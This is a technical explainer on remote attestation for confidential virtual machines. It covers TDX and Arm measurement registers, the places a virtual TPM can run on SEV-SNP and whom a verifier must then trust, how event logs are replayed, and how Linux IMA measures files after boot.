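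The driver lets an administrator extend all four registers, including those that describe the boot. According to a comment in an earlier draft, *[PATCH v3 3/5] x86/tdx* (Xing, 2025), users would have had access only to RTMR[2] and RTMR[3]. Nobody can use the wider access to hide a bad boot loader whose digest is already in RTMR[1], because extending the register again can't restore an approved value. Extending a register that holds an approved value would change it, and the VM would then fail verification until someone relaunched it. But if the firmware and boot loader left a register at zero, a later program could extend it with whatever digests a verifier expected.

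### Arm CCA and SEV-SNP

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) has a similar set of registers. It calls a confidential VM a Realm and gives each one a Realm Initial Measurement, which is fixed, like MRTD, and four Realm Extensible Measurements, which the guest can extend, like RTMRs. The hash algorithm depends on how the host configured the Realm. Mujawar (2026), in *[PATCH 1/3] arm64*, allows for digests of up to 64 bytes, while TDX always uses 48. Mujawar's proposed Linux driver would show the registers through the same kind of sysfs files.

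Arm had less of a convention for which register holds which measurement. Jean-Philippe Brucker of Linaro, who was looking into the interface for Arm, wrote in the 2024 discussion of Xing's draft that the mapping still needed formalising and suggested following the one for TDX.

Mujawar's proposal revived the argument about logs. Gunthorpe (2026) asked what use extendable measurements were if they had no log and programs read them back without a signature. Poulose (2026) replied that Linux already provided the signed report through a separate interface, and that the plan was for firmware to record the boot in the registers. This answers the point about signatures, but a verifier would still need a log to interpret the measurements of a Realm that keeps loading software after boot.

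SEV-SNP has no runtime measurement registers. Instead, the guest can keep an extend-only record in software and put a hash of it in the report data field, or it can use a virtual TPM such as Google's. Software, not AMD's secure processor, signs the PCR values in Google's virtual TPM.

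## Where can a virtual TPM live, and whom must the verifier then trust?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys and keeps a record of what a computer has loaded. A virtual TPM (vTPM) does the same in software. Whoever controls the place where that software runs can change the record and sign it, so a verifier needs to know where a vTPM runs before relying on it.

### What a TPM adds to a hardware report

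The TPM in a PC usually has 24 PCRs, which software extends in the same way as RTMRs. Google Cloud's vTPM keeps three sets of these registers, called banks, one each for SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-384.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes two kinds of TPM key. The endorsement key (EK) identifies the TPM, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for its public half. An attestation key (AK) signs statements about the PCRs. The private half of each key should never leave the TPM.

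To get a quote, a verifier sends a nonce and a list of PCRs. The TPM takes those registers from one bank, in numerical order, and computes

`summary = H(PCR_a || PCR_b || ...)`

The virtual TPM then signs the summary and the nonce with the AK. The quote doesn't contain the register values, so the guest sends them separately and the verifier recomputes the summary from them. Because the verifier chooses the registers, it can request PCR 7 alone and check the Secure Boot policy separately from the boot order. TDX combines the two in RTMR[0].

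A vTPM is attractive mainly because existing software works with TPMs. Linux's IMA extends PCR 10, and disk-encryption tools can release a key only when chosen PCRs hold expected values. *Unifying Confidential Attestation* (Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik, 2022) proposed a vTPM as one way to give guests the same interface on every maker's hardware. AMD's processors, Intel's processors and IBM's mainframes all produce different evidence, but a guest that uses a TPM would need little or no change to move between them.

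Below, forging a PCR value means producing a valid quote for a value that the guest's software never built up by extending the register. It does not include recording a misleading digest, which any software with access to the TPM can do because a TPM, like the TDX module, accepts any digest it is given.

### A vTPM in the host

Google's Shielded VM vTPM runs outside the guest, under the control of the host's hypervisor. The host requests a certificate for the AK from Google's certificate authority and places it in the vTPM's storage. On SEV-SNP machines, Google Cloud calls the launch digest "hardware attested" and the later measurements in the vTPM "software attested". On its machines with plain SEV, AMD's older technology, the processor only encrypts memory, and all the evidence comes from the vTPM.

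In this arrangement, the hypervisor could forge any PCR value because it controls both the registers and the signing key. It also carries the guest's commands to the vTPM and could drop or alter them. In either case, the quote would still have a valid signature and a valid Google certificate. A verifier that accepts such a quote is trusting Google's hypervisor and everyone who can change it.

Such a quote still helps against attacks from inside the guest. An intruder with administrator rights in the VM can't reach the vTPM's registers or its key, and so can't remove an entry. A customer who worries more about malware than about Google may find that sufficient.

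### A vTPM in the provider's paravisor

SEV-SNP can divide a guest into four privilege levels, called VMPLs. The KVM Forum slides *COCONUT SVSM on KVM* explain that software at VMPL0, the highest level, has full access to the guest's memory by default, and that lower levels can't access pages belonging to higher ones. All four levels are inside the encrypted VM. If a vTPM runs at VMPL0 and the operating system at VMPL2, neither the host nor the guest's kernel can read the vTPM's keys or change its registers.

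A paravisor is a layer of software in this position, usually supplied by the cloud provider. It can handle the special requirements of a confidential VM for an operating system that wasn't written for one. Microsoft's paravisor for Azure is the open-source OpenHCL. *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026), which compares four clouds, cites a Microsoft article that places Azure's vTPM at VMPL0 and the guest operating system at VMPL2.

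In Suzaki's own test on Azure, the hardware report showed level 0, and Suzaki asks in the slides whether the true level is 2. The report probably shows the level of the software that requested it. On Azure the guest gets its evidence through the vTPM, so the requester was probably the paravisor.

On Azure, the host shouldn't be able to forge a PCR value as long as AMD's isolation holds. Microsoft could forge one by deploying a paravisor that signs false values, and so could someone who exploited a bug in the paravisor Microsoft deployed. An altered paravisor would change the launch digest, but customers would notice only if they had a reference value for the build Azure is supposed to run. Publishing the source code helps if customers can connect it to that digest. Outside researchers could not make that connection for WhatsApp's VM images.

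### A vTPM that the customer can measure

AMD's specification for a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) defines how an operating system at a lower privilege level calls services at VMPL0. In *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), Narayanan, Almási and colleagues at IBM and the University of Utah put a vTPM into an SVSM, giving each confidential VM its own vTPM. Many earlier designs used a central manager for all the vTPMs on a machine, so a single break-in could expose every customer's keys.

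This vTPM runs in the same position as Azure's, but the customer provides the code. The SVSM is open source and is part of the VM image, next to the firmware. A customer who builds it can calculate the expected launch digest and reject a VM that reports a different one, so the provider cannot substitute its own vTPM unnoticed.

An attacker could still forge a PCR value by exploiting a flaw in AMD's hardware, stealing AMD's signing keys, or exploiting a bug in the SVSM or the TPM code that runs inside it. The paper assumes this code is free of bugs. The vTPM's keys must also be generated from unpredictable random numbers. Some AMD processors once had a fault that made the random-number instruction return a constant, and anyone who could guess the vTPM's starting values could recreate its attestation key. As a precaution, Narayanan and colleagues suggest mixing in a second secret from AMD's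 secure processor.

The guest and the vTPM communicate through a page of encrypted memory. The guest writes a command to the page and passes control to the hypervisor, which resumes the virtual processor at VMPL0. There, the SVSM reads the command, writes its response to the same page and returns control to the guest. The hypervisor handles every switch but can't read or alter the message, and it can't suppress a command without halting the VM.

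COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source project written mostly in Rust, also provides a vTPM at VMPL0. According to FOSDEM's *Updates on Coconut SVSM* (2025), the vTPM uses the TPM reference code, which is written in C, and the OpenSSL cryptography library. As long as this code runs inside COCONUT's kernel, a serious bug in how it handles a command could expose everything at VMPL0. COCONUT-SVSM's *Development Plan* includes moving the vTPM into a separate process with fewer privileges.

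The project also plans a paravisor mode, so the two terms overlap. With either one, a verifier needs to know which code ran at VMPL0 and who can vouch for it.

### How the hardware report vouches for the vTPM's key

A physical TPM comes with a certificate from its manufacturer. A vTPM that generates its keys when the VM boots has no manufacturer to sign for it, so Narayanan and colleagues use AMD's hardware report instead:

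1. The host loads the SVSM and the firmware into the VM's initial memory, and AMD's secure processor includes both in the launch digest.
2. The SVSM starts first, at VMPL0, and creates a new EK from random numbers that the processor supplies.
3. The SVSM requests a hardware report and puts a hash of the public EK in the report data field. It encrypts this request with a key that belongs to VMPL0.
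4. The secure processor signs a report containing the launch digest, the requester's privilege level and the hash.
5. The SVSM stores the report in the vTPM, in the place where the manufacturer's certificate would normally go.
6. A program in the guest sends the verifier the report, the public EK and a public AK.
7. The verifier checks AMD's signature and the launch digest, confirms that the privilege level is 0, and compares the hash with the EK it received.
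8. The verifier encrypts a secret to the EK, together with a hash of the AK. The vTPM reveals the secret only if it holds both keys, so a correct answer proves that they belong to the same vTPM.
9. From then on, the verifier sends nonces and accepts quotes that the AK has signed.

In step 7, the verifier must check both the privilege level and the launch digest. Software at any level of the guest can request a genuine report and choose the report data, so without the privilege check, a compromised operating system could present its own key as the vTPM's. The privilege check alone isn't enough, because the provider could start the VM without an SVSM. The whole operating system would then run at VMPL0, and its reports would also show level 0. The verifier can detect this from the launch digest, which identifies the software that started at that level.

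The report in step 5 dates from when the VM booted and doesn't include the verifier's nonce, so freshness comes from the quotes in step 9. An old report can't be used for a different vTPM, because the hash in it won't match that vTPM's EK.

AMD's specification has a more general procedure for the same purpose. Gilbert, a Red Hat developer, pointed out on a kernel mailing list that this procedure includes the vTPM's public EK in the data an SVSM supplies about a service. *confidential computing*, sample code for the Japanese provider Sakura, shows how a customer can request a report for such a vTPM. The customer first generates a 512-bit nonce on a trusted computer.

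After a verifier accepts the vTPM, it can use PCR 10 to check a log of files that the guest opened or executed. If the host ran the vTPM, the verifier would have to trust the host for this check. Imamura likewise states that evidence about a secret script fits the trust model of a confidential VM when the vTPM runs at a privilege level isolated from both the guest operating system and the hypervisor.

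### The prototype and its speed

Narayanan and colleagues added 1,500 lines of code to AMD's open-source SVSM. They also included Microsoft's reference TPM code, a cryptography library and a reduced C library, since an SVSM has no operating system to provide basic functions. They ran the prototype on servers with AMD EPYC processors.

The researchers tested the whole procedure with Keylime, an open-source system that checks fleets of computers through their TPMs. In Keylime, an agent on each machine registers its keys with a registrar, and a verifier requests quotes and checks them against logs and a policy. The researchers changed only the part that authenticates the TPM, so that it accepted AMD's report instead of a manufacturer's certificate. The rest of Keylime worked as before. They analyzed attacks such as a fake vTPM by reasoning through the design, and did not report trying them against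 the prototype.

They also timed four commands, running each 3,000 times and repeating the experiment three times. For comparison, they used an ordinary VM with a vTPM in the host, and a computer with a physical TPM. The conference version of the paper, Narayanan (2023), gives these average times in microseconds:

| Command | vTPM in an SVSM | vTPM in the host | Physical TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the PCRs | 3.3 | 15.4 | 30,026 |
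| Extend one PCR | 2.4 | 4.4 | 9,359 |
| Produce a quote | 10.2 | 49.5 | 262,143 |
| Create a primary key | 8.5 | 30.4 | 192,918 |

The SVSM version was faster than the host's on every command, by a factor of 1.8 for extending a register and almost 5 for a quote. Commands to both pass through the hypervisor, but the host version also sends each one through a socket to a separate program. Moving the vTPM inside the protected VM did not slow it down in this test.

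The comparison with the physical chip is less certain. According to the paper, physical TPMs are generally an order of magnitude slower than software ones, but by these numbers the chip is 3,900 to 25,000 times slower. If the figures for the two software versions were really in milliseconds, the chip would be about 4 to 26 times slower, which is closer to the paper's description. The two software versions would rank the same either way.

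### What happens when the VM reboots

A physical TPM keeps its identity and some stored data when the power goes off. To do the same, a vTPM would have to save that state in a file, which in a cloud usually means on a disk that the host controls. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this with an ephemeral vTPM, which creates new keys at every boot and saves nothing. The host therefore has no state file to steal, alter or replace, and the vTPM can start without a secret from the customer. Bottomley noted in an earlier discussion of the design that an ephemeral vTPM is bound to the hardware only once.

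However, the VM loses its TPM identity at each reboot and has to register with the verifier again. It also loses access to sealed secrets, which only a particular TPM can decrypt. This is a problem for disk encryption keys, which have to survive a restart.

The paper solves this by adding an intermediate key. The customer seals the disk key under this intermediate key once, and can include the sealed disk key in the VM image because it is useless without the intermediate key. At each boot, the customer verifies the VM, then encrypts the intermediate key to the vTPM's new storage key and sends it. The vTPM can then unseal the disk key. This works with an ephemeral vTPM, but somebody has to run a service that verifies the VM and sends the intermediate key at every boot.

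COCONUT's developers want ordinary Linux systems to run as confidential guests with as few changes as possible. KVM Forum's *Coconut-SVSM* (2024) lists goals that include VMs that can stop and restart, update themselves, and unlock their disks automatically based on PCR values, without the guest operating system having to handle attestation. These goals require a vTPM whose keys persist across restarts. In the planned design, the host stores the vTPM's state in encrypted form, and the SVSM receives the decryption key from outside after proving its identity through attestation.

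A persistent vTPM can keep its identity and sealed secrets, but the host can try to give it an older copy of its saved state. Encryption prevents the host from reading the state, and an integrity check can detect changes to it, but a complete copy from last week would still decrypt and pass the check. If the customer had deleted a key since then, the old copy would restore it. Detecting an old copy requires a record of the latest version somewhere the host can't reset.

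A persistent EK also weakens the argument that an old hardware report is useless, because a report from before an SVSM update could still match the EK even though the VM now runs different code. A verifier would need a new hardware report that includes a nonce the verifier chose, or some other proof that the report belongs to the current boot.

KVM Forum's *COCONUT SVSM* (2025) announced progress on a stateful vTPM in September, and developers were still reviewing the storage code that autumn. A task in Red Hat's issue tracker, *review upstream PR: CocoonFS storage*, describes the code as an encrypted format with a demonstration of a persistent vTPM, and calls it important for making the vTPM fully functional.

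### Which program wrote the report data?

In the SVSM design, the verifier can determine where the report data came from, because the privilege level and launch digest identify the software that requested the report. Applications often need a separate report. For example, the document-summarising service might request one containing a hash of its connection key. This request comes from the guest operating system's privilege level, where many programs may be running.

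A verifier might combine that report with a vTPM quote covering the boot software and an IMA log of the files that ran later. In June 2026, Zen Ishikura and five colleagues argued that this usual combination doesn't prove where the report data came from. They presented *Binding Application-Layer Provenance to CPU-rooted Attestation in Confidential VMs* at HAP '26, the *First Workshop on Holistic Architecture for Privacy in Clouds, Edges, and IoT*.

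They point out that nothing connects the application's key and the report data to the boot measurements, and that the verifier can't tell which software constructed the report. Suppose the IMA log lists the company's approved attestation agent along with two hundred other programs. The hardware report proves that something in the VM chose the 64 bytes of report data, and the log proves that the agent ran, but neither proves that the agent chose those bytes. If another program with access to the report interface had chosen them, the PCRs and the log could look the same.

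The proposed repair puts a signing service in the guest's kernel. Ishikura's group calls it a pseudo-CA, after the certificate authorities that vouch for keys on the web. The guest assembles a bundle `E` containing:

- the verifier's nonce and the boot parameters
- the public keys of the pseudo-CA and the agent, with the signatures that certify them
- the IMA log, the PCR values, and the launch measurement or reference values

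It then puts `D = H(E)` in the report data field. The verifier hashes the bundle it received, compares the result with the signed report data, and checks the bundle's contents.

The hash prevents anyone from changing the bundle after the processor has signed the report. It can't prove who assembled the bundle, since any program that can request a report can also hash a list of its choice. The signatures have to provide that proof, which depends on the pseudo-CA certifying only the right agent. The verifier therefore needs evidence of which kernel booted, either from the launch digest or from a vTPM that it has reason to trust. Someone who took control of the running kernel could use the pseudo-CA to certify another program.

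### Options for a vTPM on TDX

TDX guests can use RTMRs to record measurements of software loaded later, but programs written for a TPM still need PCRs, an EK and TPM commands. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik noted in 2022 that TDX had fewer RTMRs than a TPM has PCRs, and no VMPLs to protect a software TPM from a malicious kernel. The simplest option would be to put the TPM in the guest kernel, but an attacker who compromised that kernel could forge every PCR value.

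Intel's TD partitioning offers a separation similar to AMD's privilege levels. The COCONUT project plans to support it in stages, starting with getting the SVSM to boot in a TDX guest. With TD partitioning, a vTPM could have the same protection from the guest's kernel as one at VMPL0.

The vTPM could also run in a second confidential VM. Narayanan's conference paper suggests this for hardware without a protected space inside the guest, and COCONUT plans a "service-VM" mode that would allow it. The guest and the vTPM's VM would have to verify each other and encrypt their messages, because the traffic between them would pass through the host. If one such VM served many guests, an intruder who broke into it could forge PCR values for all of them.

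Google keeps its host-run vTPM on TDX machines for software that needs a TPM. Google Cloud says customers don't have to trust it unless they run such software, because the RTMRs hold the boot measurements independently. Two methods link the vTPM's evidence to the TDX quote:

- Phala's *attestation integration*, documentation from a company that sells confidential computing services, has the verifier check that the vTPM's quote contains a SHA-256 hash of the TDX quote. This pairs the two quotes, but the hypervisor could still sign false PCR values alongside a genuine hash.
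- *Proof of Cloud* (2025) compares measurements that appear in both the PCRs and the TDX quote. A false PCR value would show up as a mismatch if the same measurement is also in the quote. The comparison can't check a PCR that has no counterpart there, such as an IMA record that the guest keeps only in PCR 10.

*Proof of Cloud* aims to show that a confidential VM is running on a particular provider's platform. The provider's signature on the vTPM is useful evidence of this, but a customer who wants protection from the provider can't rely on that signature to verify the VM's contents.

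### Support in Linux and the clouds

A guest needs a driver to use a vTPM in an SVSM. In early 2025, COCONUT's developers were still working to add drivers to Linux and the standard virtual firmware. Sakura's sample code now requires Linux 6.16 or later and checks that the kernel has loaded a driver named `tpm_svsm`.

The host must also support the privilege levels. In 2024, the official version of KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, did not support VMPLs. COCONUT's plan as of November 2025 still listed the work under the name "planes", a general mechanism meant to cover both AMD's VMPLs and Intel's TD partitioning. Red Hat has since updated its COCONUT package to the January 2026 development release, according to its issue tracker.

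Suzaki's comparison from February 2026 shows how much the clouds differ even on the same type of processor. On each SEV-SNP service, Suzaki stored an EK and an AK in the vTPM, restarted the VM and looked for them again:

| Cloud | Privilege level reported for the guest OS | How the guest gets the SNP report | Stored keys after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0 | SEV guest device | Still present |
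| Azure | 0, though possibly 2 in reality | vTPM device | Still present |
| Google | 0 | SEV guest device | Still present |
| Sakura | 2 | SEV guest device | Gone |

Sakura uses COCONUT-SVSM, and the missing keys are what we would expect from an ephemeral vTPM. On AWS and Google, the operating system runs at the highest privilege level, so no higher layer inside the guest can protect a vTPM. Suzaki cautions that the vTPMs on AWS, Azure and Google may fall outside what the hardware report can verify, and that customers don't know how confidentially the clouds store the keys when a VM is off. Whether the report can verify Azure's vTPM depends on whether the customer can identify the paravisor from the launch digest.

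The two TDX services in the comparison also differ. Google's quote had values in RTMR[0] to RTMR[2], but on Azure all four RTMRs were zero, and the guest had no event log for them. Azure's VM had booted a kernel, so the record of that boot was presumably in its vTPM. On Azure, a verifier written for Google's RTMRs could check only MRTD. Suzaki warns that such differences could make it harder to move a confidential VM between clouds.

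## How does a verifier turn a register value back into a list of what ran?

An RTMR holds 48 bytes however many loads the guest has recorded, and a verifier can't recover the separate digests from those bytes. The verifier could compute the acceptable values in advance, but there are soon too many. Ten services that may start in any order can leave 3,628,800 different values in a register, or about 3.7 billion if each service has two acceptable versions.

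With an event log, the verifier needs only 20 reference values for those services, one for each version. The log lists what the guest's software extended into each register, in order and usually with a description of each item. The Trusted Computing Group's *Canonical Event Log Format* (2020), a draft from the industry body behind the TPM standard, allows insecure storage of the log because the verifier can detect tampering by checking the log against the signed register values. The guest can therefore keep the log in an ordinary file and send it with the quote.

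### The boot log and the CCEL

PC firmware writes its log in a format that the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) defined. The first record specifies how to parse the rest and which hash algorithms the log uses (Mutai, 2025, *Event Log Library*). Each later record contains a register number, an event type, one digest per hash algorithm, and event data. The records have no serial numbers, so their position in the log gives their order. This is adequate for firmware, which makes a limited number of measurements and then stops.

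Confidential VMs use the same format, according to Sathyanarayanan's Linux patch *efi/libstub*. On TDX, the virtual firmware logs its own measurements, and the boot loaders add theirs through a firmware interface. The firmware then gives the operating system an ACPI table called the CCEL (Confidential Computing Event Log), which contains the address and length of the reserved memory that holds the log. Programs can read the log through sysfs, using code that Sathyanarayanan added in *ACPI*.

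Records can go missing even if nobody has tampered with the machine. Intel's definition of the firmware interface allows an extend to succeed when the log has no room for the event, which leaves the register with a digest that the log lacks. On machines with a TPM, the last boot events are in a separate table, according to the Linux kernel's *TPM Event Log*, so a program that reads only the main log will miss them. The verifier can't tell a lost record from a deleted one, so it has to reject the log in either case.

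### Logs kept after boot

Firmware stops logging once the operating system takes over. IMA keeps its own list of the files it measures, and other programs that extend an RTMR have to keep their own logs. systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, logs its TPM measurements in `/run/log/systemd/tpm2-measure.log`. Google's record type for containers, documented on pkg.go.dev, has fields for the image's digest, its arguments, its environment variables and the GPU's confidential mode. *An Unified TPM Event Log for Linux*, a talk at the 2023 All Systems Go! conference, proposed replacing these separate logs with a single log for the whole system.

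When two programs share a register but keep separate logs, each log gives the order of its own entries but not how the two sets were interleaved. If each program has made ten entries in RTMR[3], the verifier may have to try up to 184,756 orderings to find the one that matches the register value.

The Canonical Event Log format, or CEL, gives logs from different sources a common structure. Every record has four fields: a record number, a register number, the digests and the content. Each register has its own sequence of record numbers, so programs that share a register and a counter would avoid the interleaving problem. If a guest runs out of space for records and has to move older ones elsewhere, a gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing. The Trusted Computing Group published the current version, 1.1, in October 2025.

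CEL can also wrap existing boot and IMA records. When kernel developers discussed a log for RTMRs, Bottomley noted that IMA entries could be converted to the firmware's format, but that no existing IMA tool would be able to parse the result. Xing replied that CEL follows the same design as the firmware's format and that systemd already uses a subset of CEL.

### Replaying the log

Once it has a quote and a log, a verifier should work in this order:

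1. Check the quote's signature and nonce, and confirm that the quote covers the registers in question.
2. For each register, start a simulated copy at its initial value, normally zero, and extend it with the logged digests in order.
3. Compare each result with the signed value, and reject the log if they differ.
4. Judge each entry against the reference values.

A small example shows what replay can detect. Suppose the document-summarising VM records its service, container and model with the toy digests 12, 45 and 30, and replace SHA-384 with the rule

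`r' = (10r + d) mod 97`

where `mod 97` means the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0 and becomes 12, then 68 (the remainder of 165), then 31 (the remainder of 710). The processor signs 31. The table shows what the verifier would compute from three different logs:

| Log the verifier receives | Simulated register after each entry | Matches the signed 31? |
|---|---|---|
| Service 12, container 45, model 30 | 12, 68, 31 | Yes |
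| Service 12, model 30, container 45 | 12, 53, 90 | No |
| Service 12, model 30 | 12, 53 | No |

A mismatch doesn't reveal which entry is wrong, because the quote contains only the final value.

The toy rule shows the logic but is not secure. It has only 97 possible results, so false histories are easy to find. For example, a log containing just 12 and 8 also ends at 31. With SHA-384, finding a false log that ends at the same value is impractical.

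The verifier has to check the signature first because anyone can write a log and a register value that agree with each other. pkg.go.dev's *Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes a flaw in Google's attestation library, which could accept a quote that did not cover all the registers and then replay the log against values that no TPM had signed. Google fixed the check in version 0.4.0.

### Which parts of a record the digest covers

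Replay uses only the digests, their order and their register numbers. A boot record contains other information as well, and some of it has no protection:

| Part of a TCG boot record | How a verifier can detect a change |
|---|---|
| Digest | Replay gives a different value |
| Register number | Replay gives different values for both registers |
| Position among entries for the same register | Replay gives a different value |
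| Event data, where the digest is a hash of that data | Hash the data and compare it with the digest |
| Event data, where the digest is a hash of something else | No way to detect it from the log |
| Event type | No way to detect it from the log alone |

The verifier has to hash the event data, as the fourth row shows, because the replay would still succeed if someone changed the data but left the digest alone. The fifth row applies to firmware code, for example, where the digest is a hash of the code but the event data may be only a name or a hint about where the code came from. The Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to trust any field they haven't verified.

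Some records have no protection because the firmware never extends them into a register. Microsoft's *TPM Replay Event Log Documentation* describes such records as informative data. They include the log's first record, which specifies how to parse the rest.

CEL distinguishes critical data, which the verifier needs for its decision, from informative data. Whoever defines a record type decides which parts of it to hash. In the older IMA records that CEL can wrap, the digest covers the file's hash and path but not the name of the record's template. CEL's newer IMA format and Google's container records hash the entire content field.

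A verifier can still use unprotected fields to look up reference values. If a record is labelled "firmware 2.4", the verifier can compare the digest in the log with the reference digest for version 2.4. A false label would lead to the wrong reference digest, and the comparison would fail. But a verifier that accepted the entry because of its label would be relying on text that anyone with access to the log could have written.

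Reading the event data also exposes the verifier to bugs in its own software. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-12681* (2026) reported that Google's attestation library misread part of the boot log and could add hashes from it to the verifier's trusted list. Rust Digger's *measurement log*, a design note for Arm guests, describes a host that places the log in the guest's memory without measuring it, so the program that parses the log must handle invalid sizes and values.

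Google's *attest* (2023) therefore advises that it is generally much safer to rely on raw PCR values and use the log only for debugging. However, Google's *Go Event Log* acknowledges that it is difficult to build a policy on raw values. The advice is practical for boot registers that have only a few acceptable values. When a register records containers and models for months, the verifier has little choice but to read the log.

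### When the log matches but the answer is wrong

Keylime's *Attestation Security* distinguishes the measuring environment, which is the software that hashes items and writes the log, from the certifying environment, such as a TPM, which signs for the digests it received. A successful replay shows that the log agrees with what the TPM or TDX module received, but not that the measuring software described events accurately.

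In the toy example, someone could relabel the container as "approved text converter" without changing its digest, 45, and replaying the log would still give 31. If the VM then started a fourth program without extending the register, the signed value would remain 31 and the three-entry log would still match. Replay can detect a missing log entry only if the register was extended with that entry's digest.

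Whether the log is complete therefore depends on the software that made the entries, which the boot log can help identify. If the boot log contains the digest of a kernel the verifier accepts, and that kernel measures every file of a certain kind before use, then the absence of such a file from the later log is evidence that it was not used. Keylime recommends verifying the earlier log before trusting the later one.

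Any program with access to the register can also add entries. This is less of a problem for the boot log, which marks the transition from firmware to the operating system, so a boot event after that point would make no sense. A log of software loaded at runtime has no natural end, and an extra entry looks like any other.

The verifier also has to decide what to do with digests it doesn't recognise. An unfamiliar digest might belong to a security fix released that morning or to malware, and the verifier can't tell which from the digest alone. A relying party that is about to release a key should withhold it until somebody has identified the item, even though this will cause false alarms after software updates.

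### Varying order and growing logs

Linux starts many services in parallel, so two boots of the same image can record the same items in different orders. Each log will replay to its own signed value, and a verifier that checks each entry individually can accept both. If order matters, for instance if the firewall must start before the container, the verifier needs a separate rule for it. Such a rule only works within a single register, because replay doesn't show whether an entry in RTMR[2] came before one in RTMR[3].

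Some entries also differ between machines. The firmware's record of the partition table includes identifiers unique to each disk, although a newer event type, which pkg.go.dev's *tcglog parser* supports, sets them to zero before hashing. Google Cloud cautions that PCR 0 can differ between two VMs made from the same image. The verifier may have to check the contents of such entries against a rule, because no single digest matches on every machine.

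According to IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, a boot log may hold 50 events, while an IMA log can hold between 10,000 and 100,000. A badly chosen policy that measures constantly changing files can produce several hundred thousand. To avoid replaying the whole log each time, the verifier can save the last register value it checked and request only the entries that follow. In the toy example, it can save the value 31 after checking the first three entries. If the next digest is 8, the new value should be 27. A reboot resets the register, so the verifier then has to start again from the beginning.

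The log may also grow while the guest is requesting a quote. IMA writes each log entry before extending the register, so the log can have extra entries at the end but is never missing one that the quote covers. The verifier replays the log until its computed value matches the signed one, and ignores the rest. If it received the toy digests 12, 45, 30 and 8 with a signed value of 31, it would stop after the third digest and leave the fourth for the next quote.

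Programs that keep their own log for RTMR[3] can use the same sequence. They also need to handle a failed extend, since an entry in the log but not in the register would make every later replay fail. They can retry the extend or remove the entry before recording anything else.

### Where reference values come from

Google's event log library supplies no reference values, so whoever builds the verifier has to provide them. A company building a verifier can hash each release of its own software and add the digest to its list. For other software, it usually depends on the publisher. Publishers can supply the values in the TCG's Reference Integrity Manifest format, a signed, machine-readable list of expected measurements. The verifier then relies on the publisher's signature, and somebody still has to decide which publishers to accept.

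Another approach is to derive the values from a machine that is already running. systemd's `systemd-pcrlock` tool predicts future PCR values from the current boot's logs, the current PCRs and a set of files containing the expected measurements of each boot component. These files use a subset of CEL's JSON encoding. According to systemd's manual, the tool can then create a policy that releases a disk key only to a boot with the predicted values. However, any unwanted software already on the running machine can become part of the expected state.

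Reference lists also need deletions. Secure Boot may accept an old boot loader with a known flaw because its signature is still valid, and the signing keys are hard to revoke without stopping many machines from booting. Keylime therefore recommends checking the boot loader's digest against a list of legitimate, up-to-date versions. When a serious flaw is found in a listed version, someone has to remove that version from the list, or the verifier will keep accepting it.

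## How does Linux IMA measure files after boot?

A log of software loaded at runtime is more convincing if the kernel writes it, because programs then don't have to report themselves. Linux has been able to keep such a log since version 2.6.30 (2009) using its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as programs execute or read them.

IMA was designed at IBM. By 2004, a computer with a TPM could measure each stage of its boot, but the standard only covered stages up to the boot loader. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) extended measurement to the kernel, its modules and the applications running on it. An operating system loads many kinds of code in an unpredictable order, and it does so almost continuously, so hashing every file at every load would slow it down.

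Their kernel kept an ordered list of measurements in its own memory and used the TPM to protect that list. The kernel also tracked which files it had measured, and rehashed a file only if it might have changed. The lists stayed short, with no more than 500 entries on one author's workstation, which was used for writing, compiling and browsing, and about 250 on a typical web server.

To test the system, the researchers installed a rootkit, a set of tools that hides an intruder, on a machine they had already measured. The rootkit replaced the machine's logging program, which was at entry 110 in the list. The replacement appeared at entry 525 with a different hash.

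### One program launch

Suppose the document-summarising VM has a vTPM and starts its Python service. With a policy that measures executed programs, IMA works like this:

1. systemd asks the kernel to execute `/usr/bin/python3`. Before running it, the kernel reaches a hook, a point in its code where it calls IMA.
2. IMA compares the request with its policy, an ordered list of rules. If no rule requires a measurement, the program runs and IMA records nothing.
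3. If a rule does require one, IMA checks whether it has already measured this file and whether the file may have changed since. An unchanged file needs no new entry.
4. Otherwise, IMA reads the whole file and hashes it.
5. IMA builds an entry from the file's hash and path, hashes that entry, and adds it to the list in kernel memory.
6. IMA extends PCR 10 with the hash of the entry.
7. The kernel lets Python run.

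Python then loads its shared libraries. The kernel maps each one into memory as executable code, which triggers another hook and the same sequence. The Linux kernel's policy reference lists other hooks for kernel modules, firmware and files that a program opens for reading. The service's script belongs to the last group if Python opens it as an ordinary file, so a policy that covers only executed programs would miss it.

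Because IMA extends the register before step 7, a malicious program can't remove its own entry. The program can still run, because measurement never blocks access to a file, according to the IMA documentation. In the 2004 design, if the kernel ran out of memory or hit another error while recording a file, it extended the TPM with a random value and then discarded that value. Nobody could then produce a list that matched the register, so the machine failed attestation until it rebooted.

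### Reading an entry

The IMA project's older wiki, by Kasatkin and mzohar, includes this entry for the program that loads shared libraries (digests shortened here):

`10 ed893b1a… ima-ng sha256:1fd312aa… /usr/lib64/ld-2.16.so`

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Register | `10` | The PCR that IMA extended |
| Template hash | `ed893b1a…` | A hash of the entry's contents |
| Template name | `ima-ng` | The format, which determines what the entry contains |
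| File hash | `sha256:1fd312aa…` | The hash of the file's contents, with the algorithm used |
| Path | `/usr/lib64/ld-2.16.so` | Where the file was when IMA measured it |

For this format, the template hash is

`H(length of file hash || file hash || length of path || path)`

A verifier recomputes this value for each entry before replaying the list against PCR 10. If someone has changed the path or the file hash, the result won't match. The 2004 version stored file names only as informal notes, which the TPM did not protect.

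The template hash in the example is a SHA-1 digest, although the file hash uses SHA-256. IMA's original list always uses SHA-1 for the template hash, which is inconvenient for a verifier that checks the TPM's SHA-256 registers. *Merge tag 'integrity-v6.10'* added a separate list to Linux for each hash algorithm the TPM has enabled.

### How the list connects to the boot

The first entry in the list has the name `boot_aggregate` instead of a path. Its file hash covers the registers that recorded the boot:

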